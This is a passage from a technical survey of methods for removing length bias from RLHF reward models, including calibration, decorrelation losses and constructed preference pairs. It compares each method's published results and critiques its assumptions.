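Retraining a reward model is expensive, and many developers use models that someone else trained. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores afterwards, without any training or new data. They assume that the score of an answer x is the sum of its true reward and a bias that depends only on its length |x|:

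$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(|x|)$$

To estimate the bias, they take a large set of scored answers and work out the expected score at each length. They use locally weighted regression. For an answer of 500 characters, the procedure selects the answers closest to that length, gives the nearest ones the most weight, fits a straight line through their scores, and reads off the line's value at 500. It repeats the fit a few times, giving less weight to answers far from the line. Because each length has its own line, the result can be a curve. The calibrated difference between two answers is

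$$\hat{\Delta}(x_1,x_2) = r(x_1)-r(x_2)-\big(\hat{r}(|x_1|)-\hat{r}(|x_2|)\big)$$

where r̂ is the expected score at a given length. Calibrating 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

The subtraction is correct only if length is unrelated to the true reward. Huang and colleagues assume that answers of any two lengths have the same true reward on average. This is false, for example, when longer answers contain more useful information on average, even if the reward model also adds a bias for length.

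| Length in words | Average true quality | Length bias | Average score | Average after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 150 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 300 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 |

A typical 150-word answer scores 1.0 more than a typical 50-word answer. Of this gap, 0.4 is bias and 0.6 is real quality, but calibration removes the whole gap. A 50-word answer of quality 1.2 then has a calibrated score of 0.2 and ranks above the typical 150-word answer, whose quality is 1.6. The reward model had ranked these two answers correctly before calibration.

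Calibration still preserves differences between answers of the same length. Huang and colleagues also include a constant that sets how much of the estimated bias to subtract when the assumption fails. In this example, subtracting 40% of the estimated bias would leave a score difference of exactly 0.6 between the 50-word and 150-word answers. But we can't tell from the scores and lengths that 40% is the right share, for the same reason that the votes in worlds A and C look alike.

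On RewardBench, calibration raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 2.9 points, or 3.1 points when applied after a length penalty. The penalty alone added a little over two points. Calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.29 to 0.02, while the penalty reduced it only to 0.21. Using the same penalty for every model undercorrects some and makes others favour short answers.

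Huang and colleagues then used calibrated scores to choose a better and a worse answer from five for each of about 60,000 prompts, and trained policies on these pairs with DPO. The table gives each policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, with the average number of characters per answer in brackets.

| Policy and reward model | Original scores | Length penalty | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
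| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% (2,404) | 50.0% (1,989) | 51.4% (1,867) |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0% (2,438) | 48.4% (1,996) | 50.5% (1,858) |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8% (2,365) | 67.5% (1,491) | 69.5% (1,798) |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2% (2,106) | 66.3% (1,426) | 70.5% (1,780) |

Calibration did best in all four cases, though the simple penalty alone achieved most of the gain in three of them. The win rate is itself adjusted to remove some of the credit for length, so it is not a neutral measure here. Results on eight other benchmarks, including maths and general knowledge, are more independent. DPO lowered the average on these benchmarks every time, but by less with calibrated reward scores. For Gemma with GRM, the average fell from 63.7 to 55.3 with the original reward scores and to 58.3 with the calibrated ones.

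Another test used eight reward models to rank 184 language models. After calibration, six of the eight rankings agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena's August 2024 ranking, and two agreed less. Arena's voters favour longer answers, so lower agreement could mean that calibration removed something useful or that it removed a bias the voters share.

### Requiring the same spread of scores at every length

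Long and short answers can have the same average score even if the long ones receive mostly very high and very low scores and the short ones receive middling scores. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) trains the reward model so that the whole distribution of scores is similar at every length.

They start from a stronger goal called counterfactual invariance. A reward model r has this property if

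$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z'))$$

for all lengths z and z′, where T(z) is the prompt and answer as they would have been if the length were z. Padded pairs test this directly. But Wang and colleagues consider such pairs hard to make, since there is no easy way to turn a given answer of length 100 into the corresponding answer of length 50. They instead enforce a condition that follows from invariance in their causal model, which is that scores and length are statistically independent.

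The procedure sorts answers into bins by length and compares the scores in every pair of bins. The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\big(E_{P}[f(s)]-E_{Q}[f(s)]\big)^2$$

Here P and Q are the distributions of scores s in two bins. The discrepancy between them is the difference in average for whichever function in a large family F has averages that differ most between the bins. With a rich enough family, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The training loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus λ times the sum of these discrepancies over all pairs of bins.

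The unconditional version compares all the answers in each bin. The conditional version compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected answers. Suppose judges preferred 60% of the long answers and 40% of the short ones, and a reward model scores every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0. Long answers then average 0.6 and short ones 0.4, so the unconditional version penalizes the model. The conditional version does not, because within each group the scores are the same at every length.

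The choice between the two versions depends partly on what counts as bias. The conditional version lets longer answers score higher on average to the extent that judges preferred them more often. This is right if those answers were better, but it preserves an error if the judges were rewarding padding. The unconditional version removes this difference in scores in both cases.

Independence is also weaker than invariance, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A reward model could add a point to long answers about cooking and short answers about history. If the dataset contains equal numbers of all four combinations of topic and length, the scores of long and short answers have the same distribution, so the penalty is zero. But padding a short cooking answer into a long one would still raise its score by a point.

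In the length experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B policies with many settings. Both versions achieved better win scores than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty, at comparable lengths. They also had reward models rank 50 answers to each prompt, and found that a larger λ moved shorter answers higher in the ranking. They interpret this as a reduction in length bias. The trend shows that the penalty works against length, but a reward model that had begun to favour short answers would produce the same trend. Testing whether the scores had become invariant to length would require scoring versions of the same answer at two lengths.

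### Fitted curves, reasoning steps and hidden factors

ODIN's loss measures only a linear relation, whereas Zhao and colleagues designed their method, FiMi-RM, for the flattening reward curves they had found. They first train an ordinary reward model and let it acquire a length bias. They then train a small network to predict the reward from length alone. Finally, they continue training the reward model on preference labels, with a second term that penalizes any correlation between its scores and the network's predictions. In this last stage they alternate between training the reward model and the network, eight steps at a time, so that the network's predictions stay accurate as the reward model changes.

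When Qwen2.5-7B reward models labelled the training pairs, DPO policies trained with FiMi-RM had a length-adjusted win rate of 62.2% and an average answer length of 174 tokens, compared with 58.9% and 244 tokens for ODIN and 58.6% and 254 tokens for an ordinary reward model. FiMi-RM's policies also scored highest on two other benchmarks, one of which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The comparison with ODIN depends on Zhao and colleagues' own implementation of it.

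Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CoLD*, study process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a maths problem. Unlike the other groups, they constructed longer versions of the same content, either by duplicating a step or by having the language model DeepSeek rewrite it at greater length with the same meaning and logic. The longer versions consistently scored higher. A duplicated step contains nothing new, so its higher score is direct evidence of a length effect, and is an error if a step's score should reflect its correctness.

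Their correction subtracts both a length penalty and the output of a learned bias estimator. One version of the estimator trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = \rho_{y=0}^2 + \rho_{y=1}^2$$

where the two terms are the correlations between corrected score and length among incorrect steps (y = 0) and among correct steps (y = 1). As in Wang and colleagues' conditional version, longer steps may score higher on average if more of them are correct. A second loss keeps the scores useful for telling correct steps from incorrect ones. In the full method, the reward model and the estimator train together, and the correlation covers all steps at once.

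In the main test, the reward model picked one of 16 solutions to each problem, eight original and eight lengthened. With solutions from Llama-3-70B, the correction raised accuracy on the MATH500 problems from 44.8% to 49.2% and reduced the average length of the chosen solutions from 556 to 313 tokens. Some of this reduction must come from including so many lengthened solutions, which a biased model would tend to pick. The gain in accuracy is more informative, because lengthening a solution should not change its final answer. Averaged over two benchmarks, the gain was 3.6 points for Llama's solutions and 1.1 points for those of two smaller models.

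In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model, CausalRM, without specifying which feature to remove. The model compresses the hidden state into two sets of numbers, called causal and non-causal factors, and computes the reward from the causal ones only. A second head is trained to predict the judges' preferences from the non-causal factors, while the rest of the model is trained to make this impossible. A third component must reconstruct the original hidden state from both sets, so that neither can be empty.

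On maths problems, CausalRM identified the preferred solution 70.1% of the time on familiar datasets and 85.6% on new ones. ODIN reached 68.8% and 83.2%, and Wang and colleagues' MMD method reached 69.3% and 83.6%. Yang and colleagues also grouped the preferred solutions into bins by length and measured how much the average normalized score varied between bins. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for the MMD method. The ordinary reward model and two other baselines gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions. This could be a bias towards brevity, but longer solutions may also belong to harder problems, where less confident scores are justified.

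CausalRM's training objective does not guarantee that the factors it treats as causal exclude length bias. If judges reward padding, length helps predict their choices, and because the objective pushes predictive information out of the non-causal factors, length could end up among the causal ones. CausalRM resisted one such shortcut quite well in a test by Yang and colleagues, who added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones before training. When they added the phrase at random to test answers, CausalRM's accuracy was 1.7 points lower than with clean training data, while an ordinary reward model's was 11.4 points lower. They did not run the same test with padding.

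### Correlation across prompts and within one prompt

Apart from CausalRM, these methods remove a relation between length and score that they measure across many answers at once.

| Method | What has to be unrelated to length | Answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | The quality score, along a straight line | Answers to many prompts in a batch |
| Post-hoc calibration | The expected score at each length | All answers in the scored dataset |
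| MMD, unconditional | The whole distribution of scores | All answers, sorted by length |
| MMD, conditional | The whole distribution of scores | Preferred and rejected answers separately |
| FiMi-RM | The score, along a fitted curve | Answers to many prompts in a batch |
| CoLD, separate estimator | The corrected score, along a straight line | Correct and incorrect steps separately |

As with the RewardBench2 correlations, pooling across prompts can misrepresent how a reward model chooses between answers to the same prompt. Here are two imaginary reward models scoring two answers to each of two prompts.

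| Prompt | Length in words | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick question | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A quick question | 200 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| A request for an essay | 300 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| A request for an essay | 400 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Model 1 scores the longer answer one point higher on both prompts, so a policy trained with it would learn to write longer answers. The pooled correlation between length and score is still exactly zero because scores are lower on the essay prompt.

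Length doesn't affect how Model 2 scores answers to the same prompt, but its pooled scores have a 0.89 correlation with length because it scores essays higher in general. A straight line fitted to its four scores rises by 0.4 for every 100 words. Subtracting that line would put the shorter answer 0.4 ahead on both prompts, so the correction would create a bias toward shorter answers.

Training can reduce a reward model's pooled correlation with length without changing the correlation within each prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so the model can lower all its scores for prompts that attract long answers and keep the same preferences.

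The published accuracies suggest that some preference for length remains. *ODIN* reports that its quality head was 82.4% accurate on pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and 45.4% accurate on pairs in which it was shorter. Since the preferred answer was longer in 66% of pairs, the head must have scored the longer answer higher in about 0.66 × 82.4% + 0.34 × 54.6%, or 73% of them. The ordinary reward model did so in about 78%. Although the head's pooled correlation with length was −0.03, it scored the longer answer higher more often than the human judges had preferred it.

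FiMi-RM came closer to the judges' rate of choosing the longer answer, which was 58% in the data Zhao and colleagues used. They report that their Qwen model was 73.6% accurate when the preferred answer was longer and 65.7% accurate when it was shorter. By the same calculation, it picked the longer answer in about 57% of pairs, compared with 63% for their version of ODIN and 65% for an ordinary reward model. A pooled penalty can therefore reduce the preference for length within prompts, but the pooled correlation does not show by how much.

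A more direct approach is to take two answers to the same prompt and relate their difference in score to their difference in length. This would reveal the full point for model 1 and no effect for model 2, but it would still not hold content fixed. Huang and colleagues used this approach when they calibrated GPT-4's judgments on AlpacaEval, where each comparison is between two answers to one instruction, but their calibration of reward models pooled the scores of answers to different prompts.

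### When zero is the wrong target

All the methods that target length assume that removing the relationship between length and score loses nothing useful. None of them tests that assumption during training by comparing the same content at two lengths. CoLD's lengthened steps come closest to such a comparison, but Zheng and colleagues use them to demonstrate the bias and test the correction.

The assumption is most plausible where something other than length defines a good answer. Repeating a step in a maths solution does not make it more correct, so among steps with the same correctness label, there is little reason for a process reward model to score longer ones higher. Even in maths, Zheng and colleagues warn that a model which favours brevity too strongly may overlook necessary steps.

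Zhao and colleagues doubt that zero correlation between reward and length is right for open-ended answers. In their discussion of limitations, they call it an open question whether human preferences are independent of length. People often rate a thorough explanation with supporting evidence above a brief and vague one, and some prompts ask for a long answer. Either would give even a perfectly accurate reward model a positive correlation with length.

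How much a zero target costs depends on how strong the genuine relation is. Suppose that true quality has a correlation of c with length. The highest correlation with quality that any score can have, while remaining uncorrelated with length, is

$$\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

If c is 0.3, the limit is 0.95, so a reward model loses little by ignoring length, but if c is 0.6, the limit falls to 0.80. Even then, a reward model with a strong length bias may improve when its correlation with length is removed, because the correction removes more error than information. This may be why decorrelated reward models do well in tests even where the assumption behind them is doubtful. The loss is likely to be greatest on tasks where completeness matters most, such as those involving the legal documents in *JudgmentBench*.

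A correlation of zero between reward and length can also be too high. If the longer answers in a dataset are mostly padded versions of the shorter ones, quality falls with length, and an accurate reward model's scores would correlate negatively with length. Post-hoc calibration would estimate a low expected score for long answers and subtract it, which raises their scores relative to short ones. That would help if the reward model had overcorrected and was penalizing good long answers, but it would also remove a deserved penalty for padding.

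## Reward models trained on constructed pairs

Decorrelation methods leave the preference pairs unchanged and alter the reward model's training objective. Other researchers keep the usual objective and add new pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did when they lengthened rejected answers. Because these researchers control how the two answers in a new pair differ, they can break the link between length and being preferred, but they also have to decide which answer to label as preferred.

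### Answers borrowed from other prompts

The easiest way to make new pairs involves no rewriting. In *RRM* (robust reward model), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) attach existing answers to unrelated prompts.

Liu and colleagues' causal graph contains a prompt X, two answers Y₁ and Y₂, and a preference label C. The contextual signal S is how much better one answer serves the prompt than the other, so it depends on the prompt and both answers. The artefact A depends on the answers alone, and includes length, bold type, bullet points and stock phrases. S affects the label, and they prove that ordinary preference data cannot always show whether A does too. If the answer that serves the prompt better is always longer, S and A rise together, and the labels fit equally well with or without an arrow from A to C. The same problem arose in Worlds A and C.

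To separate S from A, the researchers shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt has its own two answers and four from other prompts. These six answers form 15 pairs, which the researchers label using simple rules.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own two answers | 1 | As in the original data |
| One own answer and one borrowed answer | 8 | The prompt's own answer wins |
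| Two borrowed answers | 6 | Tie |

A prompt's own answers, even those the judge originally rejected, rank above answers borrowed from other prompts because they at least address the question. Suppose we pair the egg prompt with two borrowed answers about Roman history, one of 300 words and one of 40. The seven-word egg answer ranks above both, and a reward model that goes by length would get both comparisons wrong. The two history answers tie, even though one is 260 words longer.

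Most of these pairs are so easy that a reward model would learn little from them. Liu and colleagues therefore run an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and keep those where its predicted probability is off by at least 0.2. Adding the kept pairs increases the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The longer answer is preferred in about 60% of the original pairs and in close to half of the enlarged dataset.

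Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2% with Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. The gains came from difficult chat comparisons (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers suggest that artefacts matter less in maths and coding, which would explain a lack of improvement there but not a four-point loss.

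They also used the reward models to train policies with DPO and to pick the best of 64 answers. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval.

| Use | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Mean characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
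| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |

The ordinary win rates are the more convincing evidence, because they contain no adjustment that favours short answers. RRM raised them even though its answers were much shorter. ODIN also shortened answers, but its ordinary win rate was lower than the uncorrected reward model's. On MT-Bench the two methods did about equally well.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the pairs with one borrowed answer. When Liu and colleagues left out the ties, the DPO policy's length-controlled win rate was still 51.7% and its answers were just as short.

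### Which preferences RRM treats as artefacts

In RRM's graph, an effect is an artefact if it would be the same whatever the prompt. The effect of padding fits this definition, but so does a general preference for detail. Suppose 70% of users choose the answer with a worked example, whatever they asked, because examples help them understand. This preference counts as an artefact (A), along with the effects of bold type and stock phrases, and RRM is designed to remove it. A preference for one-line answers to yes-or-no questions depends on the prompt, so it counts as signal.

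The standard is therefore whether a preference varies with the prompt, not whether users value what they chose. Liu and colleagues concede that this standard can fail for safety, which matters for every prompt. Their rules can rank an unsafe answer above a safe one borrowed from another prompt, and they treat a safe and an unsafe answer as tied when both are off topic. They suggest filtering the new pairs with a safety model, or having a model check them against general rules about safety, style and factuality. Researchers could add a rule for detail too, but they would first have to decide that detail is valuable.

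The labels are also weaker than the definition. A reward model could give any on-topic answer 2 points, add 0.4 if the answer is long, and give every off-topic answer zero. It would agree with all 14 constructed labels, because on-topic answers beat off-topic ones and off-topic answers tie, but it would still score the padded egg answer 0.4 above the short one. Only the original pair could correct this, and its label may reflect the bias that RRM is meant to remove. A genuine preference for relevant detail could survive in the same way.

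RRM, the reward model that Liu and colleagues trained, does not seem to behave like this imaginary one, or at least not to the same extent. Choosing from 64 answers by the same language model, it picked answers averaging 1,770 characters, while the ordinary reward model's picks averaged 2,992. The researchers also tested an artefact they created by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers before training. When they then added the phrase at random to new answers, RRM picked answers containing it less often than the ordinary reward model did. This is a clear improvement, because the phrase has no bearing on quality. The shorter picks are harder to interpret, since some of the longer answers may have been better.

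### Holding content or length fixed

Kim and colleagues use the same collection of preference data but rewrite the answers to compare long and short versions of the same content. They sort answers into five length bands, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens. They then randomly sample 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was in a longer band than the rejected one, and use GPT-4o-mini to write two kinds of variant.

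A content-fixed variant keeps an answer's meaning but changes its length to match the other answer in the pair. GPT-4o-mini does this by adding or removing filler, repeating or cutting sentences, paraphrasing, or changing the layout. A length-fixed variant stays in the same length band but changes the content, for example by leaving out details or replacing facts. Each kind yields more than 470,000 new pairs.

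A classifier then checks whether the content-fixed pairs kept the same content. However, Kim and colleagues trained it on the same variants, labelling every content-fixed pair as equivalent and every length-fixed pair as different. The classifier could therefore learn to recognize which instruction GPT-4o-mini had received, whether or not GPT-4o-mini had followed it. More than 99% of the content-fixed pairs passed. In one published example, a variant that was supposed to keep the content unchanged adds a remark about "his enduring popularity and influence" to an answer about a singer's albums.

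The next step is the flip test. The researchers discard the original labels and score each pair with a reference reward model. They then replace one answer at a time with its content-fixed variants and count how often the verdict changes:

$$F(A,B)=\frac{\text{number of comparisons in which the preference flips}}{\text{total number of comparisons}}$$

A pair counts as length-biased if F is above 0.5. Suppose a long answer A scores 1.2 and a short answer B scores 0.9. If A's score falls to 0.7 when GPT-4o-mini shortens it to B's length, the preference flips to B. If the preference flips in six of ten comparisons, F is 0.6 and the pair is flagged. The test flagged 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47%. F was near zero or one for most pairs, so the exact threshold matters little.

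The flagged pairs then supply new training data. Let A′ be the shortened version of A, and let A″ be a variant of A with different content but the same length. The new labels are that B beats A′ and that A beats A″. Since A′ and A supposedly have the same content, Kim and colleagues infer the order

$$A'' < A' = A < B$$

The reward models are fine-tuned on 412,286 of these pairs. In nearly all of them, the two answers are about the same length, so a model cannot fit the labels by scoring the longer answer higher.

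### One pair through the relabelling

Suppose a person preferred the informative egg answer, A, to the short one, B, for its advice on egg size and altitude. In this procedure, GPT-4o-mini might shorten A to this: "Ten to twelve minutes for a large egg from the fridge, less for a small one, longer at altitude. Then cool in cold water to stop the cooking." This version, A′, is in the same length band as B.

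| Comparison | Hypothetical scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Informative answer (A) and short answer (B) | 1.5 and 1.0 | A wins, as it did with the person |
| Shortened informative answer (A′) and short answer (B) | 0.8 and 1.0 | B wins, so the preference flips |
| New training pair, A′ and B | | B gets the label "preferred" |

If most of the other variants flip too, the pair enters the training data with B as the winner. The reward model then learns that an answer without the advice on size and altitude is better than one with it. The person chose A for that advice and would probably have chosen A′ over B as well, but no one asked them to compare those two.

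The flip may occur because the reference model preferred A only for its length, as the method assumes. It may also occur because the model penalizes the clipped style of A′, or because GPT-4o-mini cut something useful from A. The new label is the same in all three cases.

The method also mishandles genuine preferences for length. Suppose a language learner chose the padded egg answer because it makes the point twice. Shortening it removes the repetition that the learner wanted, and a reward model that had learned this preference would reverse its ranking. The label then favours B, although A′ and B now contain the same advice in about the same number of words. The correct label would be a tie, but the method excludes ties. The relabelling is correct only when the longer answer has worse content.

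The length-fixed pairs also contain questionable labels. One of the techniques is elaboration, which in the example about the singer adds the names of two hit singles and their albums. The rule that A beats A″ would mark this more informative version as worse.

The reference model's scores may also be unreliable. Kim and colleagues identify it only as OpenLLaMA-3B, which is also the name of the base language model they start from. If they used the base model without training it on preferences, its scores would be close to arbitrary. Even with a well-trained reward model, a flip would show only that the model's scores depend on length, and would not be direct evidence about the judges who labelled the original pairs.

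### What the accuracy scores measure

Kim and colleagues report large improvements after retraining a reward model that had already learned from human preferences.

| Measure | Before | After | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer | 0.249 | 0.493 | 0.5 |
| RewardBench, two answers per prompt | 0.486 | 0.506 | 0.5 |
| RewardBench 2, four answers per prompt | 0.250 | 0.276 | 0.25 |

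The first row uses only Chatbot Arena votes in which the winning answer was at least two length bands shorter than the loser. The original reward model chose the longer answer in three-quarters of these pairs. A reward model that ignored length and had no other basis for choosing would score 0.5, while one that always chose the shorter answer would score 1. The rise from about 0.25 to 0.493 is therefore good evidence that the preference for length became weaker, but not that the reward model became better at recognizing good short answers.

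Testing on pairs in which the longer answer won would show how much accuracy the correction lost on them. Suppose these pairs make up 60% of a test and the shorter answer won in the rest. If the original reward model gets 75% of the first kind right and 25% of the second, its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 25%, or 55%. A corrected model that guesses on every pair would score 50%, which is worse overall even though its accuracy doubled on pairs in which the shorter answer won.

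The RewardBench scores do not fill this gap, because they are near chance both before and after the correction. With so little general performance to lose, the similar scores are weak evidence for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the correction preserves it. Liu and colleagues' larger model scored 80.6% on the same benchmark after ordinary training.

The policies provide stronger evidence. A policy trained with the original reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 18.97% against Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 37.18% for one trained with a retrained reward model. (The main results and the appendix differ on which of two retrained reward models produced this rate. The other produced 36.06%.) The ordinary win rate also rose, from 28.45% to 32.55%, even though answers were little more than half as long. Against the newer Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled rate rose from about 2% to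 6%.

It is unclear why a reward model with near-chance accuracy would train a better policy. The constructed pairs may have taught it something that RewardBench does not test, such as to penalize vague or altered content. It may also have learned a shortcut. GPT-4o-mini wrote the losing answer in both kinds of pair described above, so a reward model could fit the labels by giving low scores to GPT-4o-mini's style. Adding pairs in which GPT-4o-mini had rewritten both answers would help rule this out.

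Retraining also has to change enough of the reward model. When Kim and colleagues used the same data but updated only a small set of added weights, accuracy on pairs where the preferred response was shorter stayed at 0.248.

### Changing one quality at a time

The flip test is designed to vary length while holding everything else fixed. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start instead from the qualities that should determine the reward. Their method, Crome, divides an answer's features into causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. They assume that the true reward depends only on the prompt and the causal attributes.

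Gemini 2.0 Flash names five causal attributes and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time. An improved version ranks above the original, which ranks above a worsened version. For the egg prompt, Gemini might make the short answer more complete by adding the advice on egg size, or make the informative answer less accurate by changing the cooking time to four minutes.

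Such changes often affect length as well. If the more complete version always wins and is always longer, the reward model could learn to reward length. Crome therefore reuses the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Completeness about eggs is worthless in an answer about Roman history, but the difference in length is still there. For these pairs, the training loss is

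$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. With a difference of 2 in either direction, it is 1.13.

RRM uses the same kind of tie, but only between existing answers. Crome's ties also cover differences introduced when Gemini improves an answer. But they share RRM's weakness, because a reward model could ignore length in off-topic answers and still reward it in on-topic ones.

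Whether Crome preserves a preference for detail depends on which attributes Gemini lists. If they include completeness, detailed answers win some of the constructed pairs without being penalised for their extra length. If Gemini lists only factuality and clarity, nothing in the constructed pairs favours detail. In either case, the pairs don't support a user's preference for repetition unless Gemini lists that as well.

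Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on about 60,000 original pairs plus constructed pairs that made the dataset 3.5 times as large. They compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, using a version of Gemma-2-9B that reads both answers at once. They tested the models on RewardBench and on reWordBench, which changes prompts and answers in ways that should not affect which answer is better.

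| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| New pairs from the training source | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |

Crome's advantage is large on the first four tests and absent on the last, where the pairs resemble the training data. One would expect this pattern from a reward model that no longer relies on shortcuts that work only on familiar data. But the results combine many kinds of change, from typos to irrelevant computer code, so the reduction in the length effect can't be determined from them. One change in reWordBench adds padding in the form of empty phrases such as "and true is true", but padding that sounds natural would be a harder test.

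The researchers also tried other kinds of neutral pairs. In one, a language model paraphrased an answer, and the two wordings were labeled a tie. In another, the model rewrote the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. These pairs are more like padded pairs because both answers address the question, but Srivastava and colleagues warn that the rewriting may alter the content. Every version with neutral pairs did better than the one without them. Pairing tied answers with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, while matching the content worked best on reWordBench.

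Some of Crome's success seems to come from Gemini's ability to identify what makes a good answer. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini in choosing the attributes and writing the pairs, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 points on reWordBench.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case, that pairs like these let a reward model learn the true effect of each causal attribute even when there are many spurious ones. The proof assumes that changing a causal attribute does not change any spurious attribute. Length usually violates this assumption, since an answer with more facts tends to be longer. The ties are meant to deal with this, but the proof does not cover them.

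### Finding the biases first

Crome does not require anyone to name the biases it is meant to remove. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, first look for the biases of a particular reward model and then build pairs to counter them. They train a language model to compare a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and describe what may have raised the first answer's score, such as repeating its main point.

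To test each description, a language model adds the feature to the low-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the high-scoring answer, which should lower it. If both scores change as expected, the feature influences the reward model, provided the edits changed little else.

To count as a possible bias, a feature must also come from a pair in which the reward model disagreed with the human preference, a requirement that the flip test of Kim and colleagues lacks. The disagreement does not prove that the feature caused the error, because the reward model could have been wrong for another reason, but it does add a standard from outside the reward model. GPT-5.5 then groups the remaining features and removes unsuitable ones.

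Using 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model, He and colleagues identified six possible biases, including padding. In their example, the original answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy", and the padded version adds a sentence beginning "In other words" that repeats the figure. A separate analysis found that the same reward model often favours direct answers without digressions, so it does not always reward extra words.

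For each bias, the researchers took 500 existing preference pairs and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include the feature the bias favors. They used GPT-4o again to check that the preferred answer was still better and that only the rejected one had the feature. For RM-Mistral-7B, about a quarter of the rewritten pairs remained after these checks and a length limit. The researchers retrained the reward models on the remaining pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs. As a control, they retrained the same models on ordinary pairs only. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial features mislead reward models.

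| Reward model | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

In all three cases, ordinary pairs alone produced at least 59% of the improvement. The targeted pairs added 3.0, 2.5 and 0.4 points. Accuracy on a general test rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX and fell by 1.3 and 0.4 points for the other two. The researchers corrected several biases together, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the padding pairs.

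The labels are easier to defend than those of Kim and colleagues, because repeating the main point of an already worse answer seldom makes it better than its rival. The weakness is the second check, which allows the feature, in this case padding, only in the rejected answer of each targeted pair. A reward model can fit these labels by penalizing padding heavily, and may then prefer a worse short answer to a better padded one. A developer could discourage this overcorrection by adding pairs in which the better answer is padded and still wins. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar overreaction in model judges by padding the better answer.

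### Where the labels come from

All four methods use existing preference data, but they obtain the labels for their constructed pairs in different ways.

| Method | Constructed pair | Winner | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | A prompt's own answer and a borrowed one | The prompt's own answer | A rule |
| RRM and Crome | Two answers to an unrelated question | Neither | A rule |
| Kim and colleagues | A shortened long answer and the original short one | The short one | A flip in a reward model's verdict |
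| Kim and colleagues | An answer and a variant with different content | The original | The instruction given to GPT-4o-mini |
| Crome | An answer and a version with one quality changed | The version with more of the quality | Gemini's choice of qualities and its rewriting |
| RewardExplainer | A preferred answer and a rejected one with padding added | The preferred answer | The existing label, checked by GPT-4o |

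RRM's rules are the least likely to mislabel a pair, since few people would prefer an answer to a different question. But its pairs are also the least similar to the choice that matters, between two relevant answers of different lengths. Kim and colleagues' pairs are much closer to that choice, but their labels are less certain. RewardExplainer's pairs are a compromise, because both answers are relevant but one was already worse.

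Even the existing labels do not all come from people. An AI model rated the responses in UltraFeedback, which is the only source of original pairs for Crome and the largest for RRM. If that model favoured longer responses, the same preference is in the data that the constructed pairs are supposed to correct.

None of the labels in the table comes from a person who read the constructed pair. Asking people about every pair would be expensive, but a small sample would give an estimate of how often the labels are wrong. Suppose people judged 200 of the pairs that Kim and colleagues relabelled, and preferred the shortened answer to the official winner in 40% of them. The standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points, so roughly a third to a half of the new labels would contradict human judgment.

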